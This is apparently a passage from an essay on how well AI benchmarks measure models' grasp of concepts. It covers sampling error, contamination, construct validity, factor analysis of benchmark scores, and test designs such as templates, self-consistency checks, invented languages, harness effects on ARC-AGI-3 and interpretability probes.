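If the model gets 90 questions right out of 100, the range is about 83 to 94 per cent. With 900 right out of 1,000, it narrows to 88 to 92 per cent.

Unlike the keystone argument, the calculation works however strange the model's mistakes are, but it applies only to the collection from which the researcher drew the poems. The model with the weather rule, for example, accepts any three lines that aren't about the weather. If one poem in ten in the collection is a false haiku of three lines about some other subject, this model scores about 90 per cent. If a magazine used it to check beginners' submissions, and half of those were false haiku of three lines about cats, the model would be wrong on half of the submissions.

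Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called this kind of support content validity. The tester defines a universe of questions, samples from it systematically and accepts that universe as the definition of what the test measures. Benchmark makers seldom define such a universe. MMLU's makers, for example, took questions from whatever practice material they could find. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) deals with this by treating the questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population". That assumption makes it possible to calculate a confidence interval, but nobody can list what the population contains, so it's hard to say which future questions the interval covers.

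A model may also answer the same question differently on another try, so *Beyond the Singular* (2025) recommends several attempts per question. Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and gets each of the other 50 right four times in five. Its expected score is 90 per cent. The standard error is 3 percentage points with one attempt per question and 1.3 with ten. Repetition reduces the error from variation between attempts, but not the error from which questions the researcher drew.

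### When the model has seen the questions

The interval is also unreliable if the model's training data contained test questions or discussions of them, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100, and it had memorised 14 of the questions and got all of those right. It then got 76 of the 86 new questions right, so it would get about 88 per cent of new questions right. If it had memorised 72, it got only 18 of the 28 new ones right, or 64 per cent. The formula gives the same interval in both cases because it uses only the total score.

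In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on MMLU and arrived at roughly these two rates, 14 and 72 per cent, by different methods. For the lower rate, they searched the web for nine questions from each of the 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the top five results contained more than 30 per cent of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer. They flagged 13.8 per cent of the 513 questions, including six of the nine in philosophy.

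A question found on the web may not be in a model's training data, and a search engine misses some questions that are. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimated the effect on accuracy at about four percentage points. They didn't measure it but multiplied the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

For the higher figure, they hid part of each question and asked the models to restore it. When they hid a wrong option, the models reproduced it exactly 14 per cent of the time and got at least half of its words 46 per cent of the time. When they hid a word in the question itself, the models supplied it 47 per cent of the time. They counted a question as memorised if a model restored either the missing word or at least half the words of the missing option. By this measure, the models had memorised 72.5 per cent of the questions on average.

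Much of this success at restoring hidden words could be good guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar compare the models with someone who picks a word at random from the whole vocabulary, but training teaches a language model to predict words from their context. Almost anyone could complete "every action has an equal and opposite". If the options are vitamins A, B12, C and D and the last is hidden, a model that suggests vitamin K has one of the two hidden words right. Restoring a wrong option exactly is better evidence of memory. Measuring how much guessing contributes would require hiding words in questions written after the models' training, which the study did not do.

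In the remaining experiment, GPT-4o reworded about 100 other questions in two ways. One version was a plain paraphrase. The other described people or things instead of naming them, so a question about Napoleon might ask about the general who lost at Waterloo. A model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on both versions than on the originals.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Indirect wording |
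|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The models scored seven points lower on average with the indirect wording, and Qwen3 and Llama dropped twice that. But a question about "the general who lost at Waterloo" requires knowing that this was Napoleon, so it may simply be harder. GPT-4o, the only model whose score didn't drop, had written the new versions. The largest drops, about 20 points each, were in law and moral scenarios, neither of which is among the 15 subjects where the web search flagged the most questions. A second table, by subject, gives an average drop of 11.5 points instead of seven, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

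DeepSeek-R1's result is odd, because random guessing would score 25 per cent and this model did best on the altered medical questions described earlier. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that it had stored the gist of the questions but not the wording. A simpler explanation would be that their software misread its long answers. That would also explain why it never restored a hidden word, when each of the other models did so at least half the time.

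The study is good evidence that MMLU questions are easy to find online and that several models are sensitive to wording, but it doesn't show how much of a score comes from memory. Until someone measures that, the interval around an MMLU score describes only how a model does on questions as public as those in MMLU.

### Do different tests agree?

A researcher who wants to claim more than this can check whether other tests of the same ability give similar results. Psychologists developed methods for this in the 1950s because they were measuring traits, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly.

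Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with the students' career aims. A measure of ambition should correlate with career aims, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

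Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two kinds of evidence in this example. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same trait, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different traits. They warned mainly that tests can agree just because they use the same method. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates had probably rated their general impression of each child. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted researchers to measure several traits, each by several methods. As Trochim notes in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, this gave researchers a practical procedure, which Cronbach and Meehl's theory had lacked.

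A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other abilities. In the 1930s, Robert Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence with parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. These parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of an ordinary mental test. So there was little reason to think the test measured a separate social ability.

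In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) looked for both kinds of evidence in the scores of 4,395 openly available models. The scores came from 19 tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The rank correlation between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list, and the lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying.

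Scores on similar tasks correlate more strongly, but scores on nearly all the tasks correlate to some extent. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Model size may have a similar effect to age, since models with more parameters tend to do better at most things. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. This adjustment may remove too much, because larger models may really be better at all 19 tasks, just as older children really do know more words.

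Kearns then used factor analysis, a method for explaining many scores by a few hidden quantities. The ordinary version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared and tended to rise with model size. Kearns's own version let model size influence the factors and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve. It produced three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. They roughly cover simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some grasp of meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

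Kearns concludes that model size created the illusion of a single general factor. But when the analysis kept the S-shaped curve and left out the adjustment for size, it gave almost the same three factors (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve, not the adjustment, seems to have split the general factor. The new factors still rise with size.

In a more demanding check in the thesis, Kearns left out one task at a time and used the factors from the other 18 to predict how the best fifth of models would score on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The factors therefore provide information about new tasks that size doesn't, but their advantage over the existing method could easily be due to chance.

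All 19 tasks are multiple-choice, which Campbell and Fiske would count as a single method, so part of the agreement may come from skill with that format. The 4,395 models also aren't independent. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates, whereas Kearns dropped only those with missing results. Even so, the results support the view that these models differ in a few broad abilities rather than 19 unrelated ones.

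### Does a benchmark need a theory?

Kearns found the factors first and then worked out what they might mean. Freiesleben (2026) argues for the opposite order in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A nomological network, an idea he takes from Cronbach and Meehl, is a stated theory of how an ability relates to other abilities and to things researchers can observe. On this view, defining reasoning means stating the laws that involve it, much as physicists defined temperature by relating it to the expansion of mercury, the melting of solids and the pressure of gases.

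Freiesleben proposes that researchers write down the network before writing any questions. For reasoning, he uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and correlates with working memory. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task and predicts any real-world result that people will use it to predict. They combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check whether it fits the theory, for instance by rising with working memory and being unrelated to emotional intelligence. If it doesn't, they have to revise the benchmarks or the theory.

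A small network for the sunk cost fallacy might include the claim that anyone who understands it can define it, spot it in a story, write a line that commits it and ignore the ticket price when advising the friend in the cinema. It might also connect these skills to other reasoning about decisions but not to counting syllables. GPT-4o's failure to write such a line would then be direct evidence against the claim that it understands the fallacy, but its trouble with haikus wouldn't.

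Other philosophers of measurement disagree about what validity requires. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability really exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for models, because researchers studying their internal workings have so far mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead judge validity by whether the evidence justifies how people interpret and use a score. Freiesleben objects that their approach doesn't explain enough about what the ability is.

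A theory of human abilities may not fit machines. Freiesleben starts from one anyway, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark scores by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and couldn't get an acceptable fit. They ended up with one general factor and another that mixed reading and writing with knowledge of particular subjects. The theory could be wrong for models, or the benchmarks could be poor. Freiesleben accepts that no simple rule decides between these explanations, but he would usually doubt the benchmarks first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are crude, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmarks would never discover that models' abilities are organised differently from ours.

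Many practitioners would say that none of this is necessary, because a benchmark only has to predict useful performance. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks and cares only whether the score predicts how well they will work. Their contemporary Anne Anastasi went further and called it "pure speculation" to say that a test measures anything beyond the result it predicts. A company that wants a model to sort invoices could likewise try several on a random sample from last year and pick the best, without asking whether it understands invoices.

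This reply is right about the invoices, and the company needs only the sampling argument. Cronbach and Meehl's answer applies to everyone else. A counsellor who uses an anxiety test has to forecast how people will behave in situations nobody has studied, and can do so only through a general idea of anxiety. People who use a chatbot are in the same position, since they bring it problems that no benchmark includes. The reply also requires a record of results to predict, and nobody has compiled one for most uses of models. Researchers did compile one in the medical study, and exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the model's help.

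So users need a theory when they go beyond what anyone has tested. Cronbach and Meehl allowed that an early theory may be little more than a summary of which results go together, as long as it makes predictions that could fail.

### Ranking is easier than crediting a concept

People often only want to know which of two models is better. Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 880. If we treat the results as separate samples, the two-point difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it may be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends comparing the models question by question. Suppose A alone was right on 30 questions and B alone on 10. Two equally good models would rarely produce a split that uneven, though they would quite often produce one as uneven as 90 to 70.

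Few benchmark papers make such checks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis that found the best models bunched closely together on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

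Contamination distorts scores more than rankings if it helps all the models about equally. The six models in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment finished in the same order on the original questions and the indirect versions, though Qwen3's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 24 points to nine. On the paraphrases, GPT-4o rose from fourth place to second. They also report that when other researchers rebuilt MMLU to remove contamination, the scores fell and the ranking changed.

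With those precautions, benchmarks are reasonably good at ranking models. They are much worse at showing that a model has a concept. Agreement between benchmarks doesn't solve this problem, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose three models define 98, 96 and 94 per cent of concepts correctly, but apply only 50, 45 and 40 per cent correctly. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, yet the best model misapplies half the concepts.

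Even a high score on application doesn't settle whether a model understands the concept. One model might get 90 per cent of the poems right because it understands haikus and miscounts a syllable now and then, while another might get the same score by following the weather rule. The interval around their scores would also be the same. To tell the models apart, the researcher has to look at which poems each one got wrong.

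## What would a test designed for machines look like?

A test designer could study a model's wrong answers and write the next exam to catch the same mistakes, as the Force Concept Inventory does for physics students. Researchers have also tried other ways of testing models, each of which drops an assumption that examiners make about people.

Strict dominance, one of the game-theory concepts in the 2025 experiment, is a convenient example because its definition is precise and a computer can check the answers. Ann chooses Top or Bottom while Ben chooses Left or Right, and each combination gives both of them a payoff. Top is strictly dominant for Ann if it gives her a higher payoff than Bottom whether Ben chooses Left or Right, so she doesn't need to guess what he will do.

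### Keystones from a model's own mistakes

A human keystone set exposes the wrong ideas that examiners know from experience with students. To build one for models, researchers would ask models a wide range of questions, collect the wrong answers, work out the rule behind each one, and then choose questions for which those rules give wrong answers.

Suppose they find models using three wrong rules for strict dominance. Some models accept ties, so they call Top dominant if it never gives Ann less than Bottom. Others add up Ann's payoffs for each choice and pick the larger total. Others call a choice dominant if it always gives Ann a higher payoff than Ben's. In both games below, Ben always gets 6, and the question is whether Ann has a strictly dominant strategy. The first number in each pair is Ann's payoff if Ben chooses Left, and the second is her payoff if he chooses Right.

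| How a model decides | Game 1: Top pays 5 or 3, Bottom pays 4 or 3 | Game 2: Top pays 3 or 2, Bottom pays 2 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | no | yes |
| Accepts ties | yes | yes |
| Compares totals | yes | yes |
| Compares Ann with Ben | no | no |

Together, the two games expose all three wrong rules, so they form a keystone set for these models. They also detect a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no".

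Working out the rules is harder than choosing the games. LeGris and colleagues did it for ARC puzzles by altering a correct program until it reproduced the wrong answer. Here, changing "greater than" to "at least" in a program for strict dominance produces the rule that accepts ties. But a wrong "yes" on Game 1 also fits the rule that compares totals. LeGris and colleagues also typically found two different programs for each human error they could reproduce. An examiner doesn't have to decide between such rules if the questions expose all of them. But this doesn't work for errors that no program reproduces, which were about half of the errors in the ARC study.

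The test designer must also check that answers marked wrong are wrong. In 1.7 per cent of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues reproduced, the altered rule fitted every example the person had seen, so the answer was arguably as good as the official one.

Models could help find questions that separate a wrong rule from the right one. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model writes a realistic case that a definition gets wrong, and a model then revises the definition. The paper gives the example of defining lying as saying something you don't believe. An actor on stage does that without lying, so a model that applied this definition literally would get the actor wrong. With a concept like lying, though, someone still has to judge whether the counterexample is good.

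Any list of wrong rules describes only the models that researchers have tested. A newer model might follow none of the three rules above but evaluate Ben's choices by comparing Ann's options, Top and Bottom, instead of his own, Left and Right. It would answer correctly in both games, because the questions in both are about Ann. To detect the mistake, the examiner could ask whether Ben has a strictly dominant strategy when Left pays him 5 and Right pays him 2, whatever Ann does. The correct answer is yes, but the model would answer no because Ben's payoffs are the same for Top and Bottom.

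Children's subtraction bugs also depend on how schools teach, but a school may use the same method for years, while developers release new models every few months. A published keystone set can also end up in the next model's training data. The set might still last longer than one model, since different models tended to fail on the same puzzles in the ARC results.

### Several kinds of task and no failures

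Models that can recognise a concept can't always construct an example of it, although an examiner would probably assume that a student who recognises strict dominance in a table can also make up a game that has it. In the detailed results of Mancoridis and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 misclassified 18 per cent of the game-theory examples and Claude 3.5 misclassified 21 per cent. But when the models had to construct games, Gemini failed every time and Claude failed only 22 per cent of the time, a bigger gap than a few faulty prompts could explain.

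The examiner can therefore set several kinds of task and credit the model with the concept only if it passes all of them. After asking for a definition of strict dominance, he might ask the model to do the following:

- **Recognise:** Does Ann have a strictly dominant strategy in Game 1?
- **Construct:** Write a game in which only Ann has a strictly dominant strategy, and it pays her 4 if Ben chooses Left and 7 if he chooses Right.
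- **Repair:** Change one number in Game 1 so that Top becomes strictly dominant.
- **Advise:** Ann's bakery can take rolls or cakes to a fair. Rolls will earn £300 if Ben's bakery also brings rolls and £400 if it brings cakes. Cakes will earn £250 or £350. She doesn't know what Ben will bring. What should she take?

The last question doesn't name the concept, so it meets Bloom's stricter standard for application. Ann should take rolls, which earn her £50 more whatever Ben does. The construction task resembles those in the 2025 experiment.

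One question of each kind would still leave a lot to luck. If a model failed 5 per cent of all questions of a certain kind, it would answer 60 random ones without a mistake only 4.6 per cent of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ is 0.046. A perfect score on 60 questions is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. In general, the limit p after n questions without a failure comes from

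(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives a p of roughly 3/n. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 questions. As with any random sample, the limit applies only to the collection from which the examiner drew the questions.

With four kinds of task and 60 questions of each kind, the examiner needs 240 questions per concept, or 7,680 for the 32 concepts in the 2025 experiment. With 300 questions of each kind, the total rises to 38,400.

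Requiring a perfect score also fails many good models. A model that gets 1 question in 100 wrong would fail a 60-question test about 45 per cent of the time. If the examiner instead asked 93 questions and allowed one mistake, the 5 per cent limit would stay the same, but that model would fail 24 per cent of the time.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference the extra questions can make. The team generated 1,600 new grid puzzles like those in ARC, 100 for each of 16 concepts, such as telling inside from outside. Each puzzle shows three examples of a rule, and the solver has to apply it to ten new grids, getting every cell right. The best of the eight language models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid on 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23 per cent.

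If the examiner had set one grid per puzzle and credited Qwen with the rule whenever its answer was right, only 37 per cent of those credits would have gone to puzzles on which it could solve all ten grids. If Qwen had had a 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten on only about 1 per cent of puzzles. Its failures were less evenly spread than that, so it must be much more reliable with some rules than with others, and the ten grids help to show which.

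Mondorf and colleagues checked the puzzles by hand, and at least one model solved all ten grids in 69 per cent of them. Faulty puzzles therefore can't explain most of the failures. The models did best on concepts that depend on position, such as finding the centre, and worse on counting, ordering and comparing objects.

### Fresh questions from a template

Teachers can usually assume that their students haven't seen the exam questions, but testers can't assume this about a model. They can instead write a template and have a computer fill in new details each time. A template for strict dominance could leave Ann's four payoffs blank. With whole numbers from 1 to 9, there are 1,296 ways to fill them in so that Top strictly dominates Bottom, and 324 ways to make a near miss, in which Top gives Ann a higher payoff if Ben chooses Left and the same payoff if he chooses Right. The computer can work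 out the right answer to each.

The template could also change the story. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard textbook example, two suspects each decide whether to confess, and confessing is strictly dominant. Suppose the examiner changes the prison sentences so that a suspect whose partner confesses gets five years for confessing too and four for staying silent. Confessing is then no longer dominant, but a model that relies on the familiar story might still say it is.

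The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2025. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, into templates. Each template fixes the solution steps and the limits on the numbers, while names, numbers and other details can change, according to *LPDS* (2026), which builds on the same templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. The models consistently did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which the researchers took as a sign of limits in logical reasoning.

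Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said otherwise. Language models make more mistakes in arithmetic with large numbers, partly because they process long numbers in pieces. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, half of the remaining drops were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the drop was also not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried, such as having the model write a short program.

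The test can't rule out small drops for the other 12 models because it had only 100 original problems. A model that gets 80 per cent of them right has a standard error of up to 4 points, so a real drop of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The larger numbers are a serious flaw because they can turn a test of reasoning into a test of long arithmetic. In the strict dominance template, the examiner can avoid this by keeping payoffs below ten.

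Długosz and colleagues also found that the models that got worse had different weaknesses. Some lost track of which quantity belonged to which object, and others had trouble with the arithmetic. A single explanation for all language models, such as a lack of reasoning, wouldn't fit these results.

GSM-Symbolic is no longer very hard, either. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemma 3 each scored about 90 per cent on it, according to *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025). Newer tests change more than names and numbers, or generate far more problems. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a way to create new versions of a problem without changing its answer, so the original answer key still works. TemplateGSM, described in *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026), contains about 7.5 million problems generated from 7,473 templates that GPT-4 wrote. Some of its problems are odd, such as one in which a woman sells 238 air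 fryers to her friends at a yoga studio in a month.

Mondorf and colleagues also made their grid puzzles with a generator, which combines a layout, a rule for choosing objects and an action to perform on them. About 6 per cent of the first batch had inconsistent rules or examples that fitted more than one rule, and the researchers had to correct them. On average, the eight language models solved 54 per cent of the grids in an older, public set built on the same concepts, but only 31 per cent in the new set. The models may have seen the older puzzles in training, or the new ones may be harder.

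A template reveals only mistakes that depend on what it changes. For example, a model that judges only haiku about the weather correctly would make mistakes on a template that varied the subject of the poem, but would get full marks on one that always used the weather and varied the words. A model can also learn the structure of a template, especially if developers train it on millions of similar problems.

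### Does the model agree with itself?

Teachers generally assume that a student has one idea of a concept, right or wrong, and uses it both to write examples and to mark them. Researchers can test this assumption on a model without an answer key, and the models in the 2025 experiment contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time. For example, a researcher could ask a model to write a game in which Ann has a strictly dominant strategy, then show it the game in a new conversation and ask whether she has one.

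Other checks use logical relations between questions. If Top is strictly dominant for Ann, it must also be her best reply to Left. A model's answers are therefore inconsistent if it labels Top strictly dominant but recommends Bottom when Ben chooses Left. Adding ten to every payoff shouldn't change its answers. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis, gives an example from ordinary language, where a model may judge it plausible that a person breathes but not that a dentist does.

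Researchers can also apply these checks to existing benchmarks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model reads a benchmark question, decides whether answering it requires a concept, and names the concept in at most three words. In response to a separate prompt, the model then judges which properties in a list fit that concept. No person has to choose the concepts or mark the answers, so the researchers can run the check on thousands of questions.

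A model that always accepts ties would pass all of these checks, as would the model that always writes and accepts 5-8-5 haikus. It would answer that Ann has a dominant strategy in Game 1, both before and after the examiner added ten to every payoff. If asked for its own example, it would probably write a game without ties and judge it correctly.

The examiner can catch this model if its definition is right. It may say that a strictly dominant strategy always pays more, then call Top dominant in Game 1, and then agree that Top and Bottom pay the same if Ben chooses Right. These three answers can't all be correct, so the model's use of the concept contradicts its explanation. Beger and colleagues looked for the same kind of contradiction between models' programs and their answers. But if the model wrongly defines a strictly dominant strategy as one that never pays less, its definition is consistent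 with calling Top dominant, and only an answer key will show that both are wrong.

### Concepts invented for the test

An examiner knows roughly what his students have learned, but he seldom knows what was in a model's training data. He can avoid this problem by inventing a concept and explaining it in the question. This also separates applying a concept from recalling it, because the question includes the definition.

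Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. The title refers to the view that language models only repeat patterns of words from their training data. The researchers described each language's rules in plain English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct results look unlike ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, two versions of Qwen, and the open models OLMo and Llama, with 50 answers per rule from each.

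In one test, researchers gave a model a list of rare letter pairs and told it to ignore them and write an ordinary story in English. In another prompt, they presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeated text from the prompt, the two stories would contain similar numbers of rare pairs. But rare pairs typically made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's ordinary stories, compared with 57 per cent in the invented language. For Llama, a base model without the usual training to follow instructions, the researchers couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of story apart.

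A harder test required models to translate between two invented languages. In one, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future, but in the other, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that copies an ending therefore gets the tense wrong. The task had about 15 such rules. Every model's output was closer to the correct answer than random strings were, and the version of Qwen that reasons before it answers sometimes got the translation exactly right. When the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, OLMo and Llama showed no clear sign of following the rules.

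Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated passages. So the models had almost certainly not memorised the answers.

The researchers claim only that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction when it conflicts with the usual patterns of text. They counted any clear movement in the right direction as evidence. That standard is enough to refute the view that models only copy, but it is far too lenient for an exam. Success with an invented language also doesn't show that a model can apply the concept of the sunk cost fallacy.

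ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, uses invented games, all of which people can solve. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things out. To set a standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level. A player's score depends on whether it finishes the games and how efficiently it does so.

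According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's score depended on its harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the "Standard" harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. It scored 99.9 per cent with the "Provider Adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and shortens long conversations. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

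OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official ranking got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

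It isn't clear which harness is fairer. People who played the games remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions. But ARC Prize wants to compare all developers' models under the same conditions, and it thinks a future general AI should be able to succeed with only its own notes. For someone who wants to use the model, the harness most like their own software is the better guide. In either case, the score describes the model and the software together, whereas a student's exam score normally describes only the student.

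ARC Prize also found that Astra's notes described the rules of the games in a shorthand that the model had made up. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of the levels. An examiner could use such notes to compare how a model explains a rule with how it applies the rule, even when nobody has taught it that rule. But the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize says it doesn't regard Astra's success as proof of general intelligence.

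### Evidence from inside the model

When a student explains a concept well, the examiner assumes that the student will use the same knowledge to apply it. Researchers can't look inside a student's mind to check, but they can record the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent.

To look for shared representations in Qwen3.5-27B, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just after it had read a puzzle's three examples, and averaged the result over eight sets of examples. They then checked whether puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring an object, produced more similar states than puzzles that required different ones. In the middle layers, they did in 73 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 72 per cent when the researchers compared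 only puzzles that looked alike. The human concepts that defined the benchmark, such as inside and outside, predicted similarity less well, at 64.5 per cent.

The model therefore seems to represent what it has to do in a puzzle, and to group puzzles differently from the people who designed them. But this doesn't show that it can apply the rule reliably, since it solved all ten grids on only 23 per cent of puzzles. VARC, a small model that the researchers trained from scratch on these puzzles, is an even clearer case. It grouped puzzles by operation in 86 per cent of comparisons but completely solved only 2 per cent of the puzzles.

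Mondorf and colleagues also stress that their evidence is a correlation, so the model might contain the information without using it to answer. They suggest testing this by changing the internal state directly, for example by moving it toward the states for recolouring, and checking whether the model starts to recolour objects.

A similar experiment could test whether a model uses the same representation to explain a concept and to apply it. Researchers would look for an internal pattern that appears both when the model defines strict dominance and when it picks out a dominant strategy, then suppress it. If the model lost both abilities but could still do other game theory, that would be good evidence that both depend on the same representation. If it could still recite the definition but no longer recognised dominant strategies, the definition would depend on something else, as it might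 for a student who had memorised it.

This experiment may be difficult because present methods have mostly worked for narrow concepts. Freiesleben mentions Paris and the Golden Gate Bridge, and strict dominance is more abstract than either, though much simpler than reasoning in general. Outside researchers would need access to a model's internal workings, which the makers of many leading models don't provide. A shared representation could also be wrong. A model that accepts ties might use the same mistaken idea both to define strict dominance and to identify it.

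### What each design can miss

| Design | What it no longer assumes | Who or what marks the answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystones from models' mistakes | Candidates make familiar human mistakes | A person or program with the right answers | New mistakes in later models |
| Several kinds of task | Someone who can do one kind can do the others | A person or program with the right answers | Rare failures and unusual cases |
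| Templates | The questions are new to the candidate | Usually a program | Mistakes that depend on details the template doesn't change |
| Self-consistency | Each candidate has one idea of the concept | The model itself | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Invented concepts | The examiner knows what the candidate has learned | Usually a program | Problems with ordinary concepts |
| Evidence from inside | Explaining and applying use the same knowledge | Researchers with access to the model | Whether the model applies the concept reliably |

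To test strict dominance, an examiner could easily combine several of these designs. One program could generate new games for every kind of task, include ties and other cases that expose known mistakes, and mark thousands of answers.

He couldn't do this for the sunk cost fallacy, because no program can reliably decide whether a character in a story stayed in the cinema because of the ticket price. If three psychologists judged each answer, as in the 2025 experiment, the 240 questions needed for a 5 per cent limit would require 720 judgements for one concept and one model. If their majority verdict were wrong on one answer in a hundred, a perfect model would be marked wrong on about two of the 240 questions and fail an exam that allowed no mistakes. The tests therefore take the most work and are least reliable for concepts that depend on judgement.
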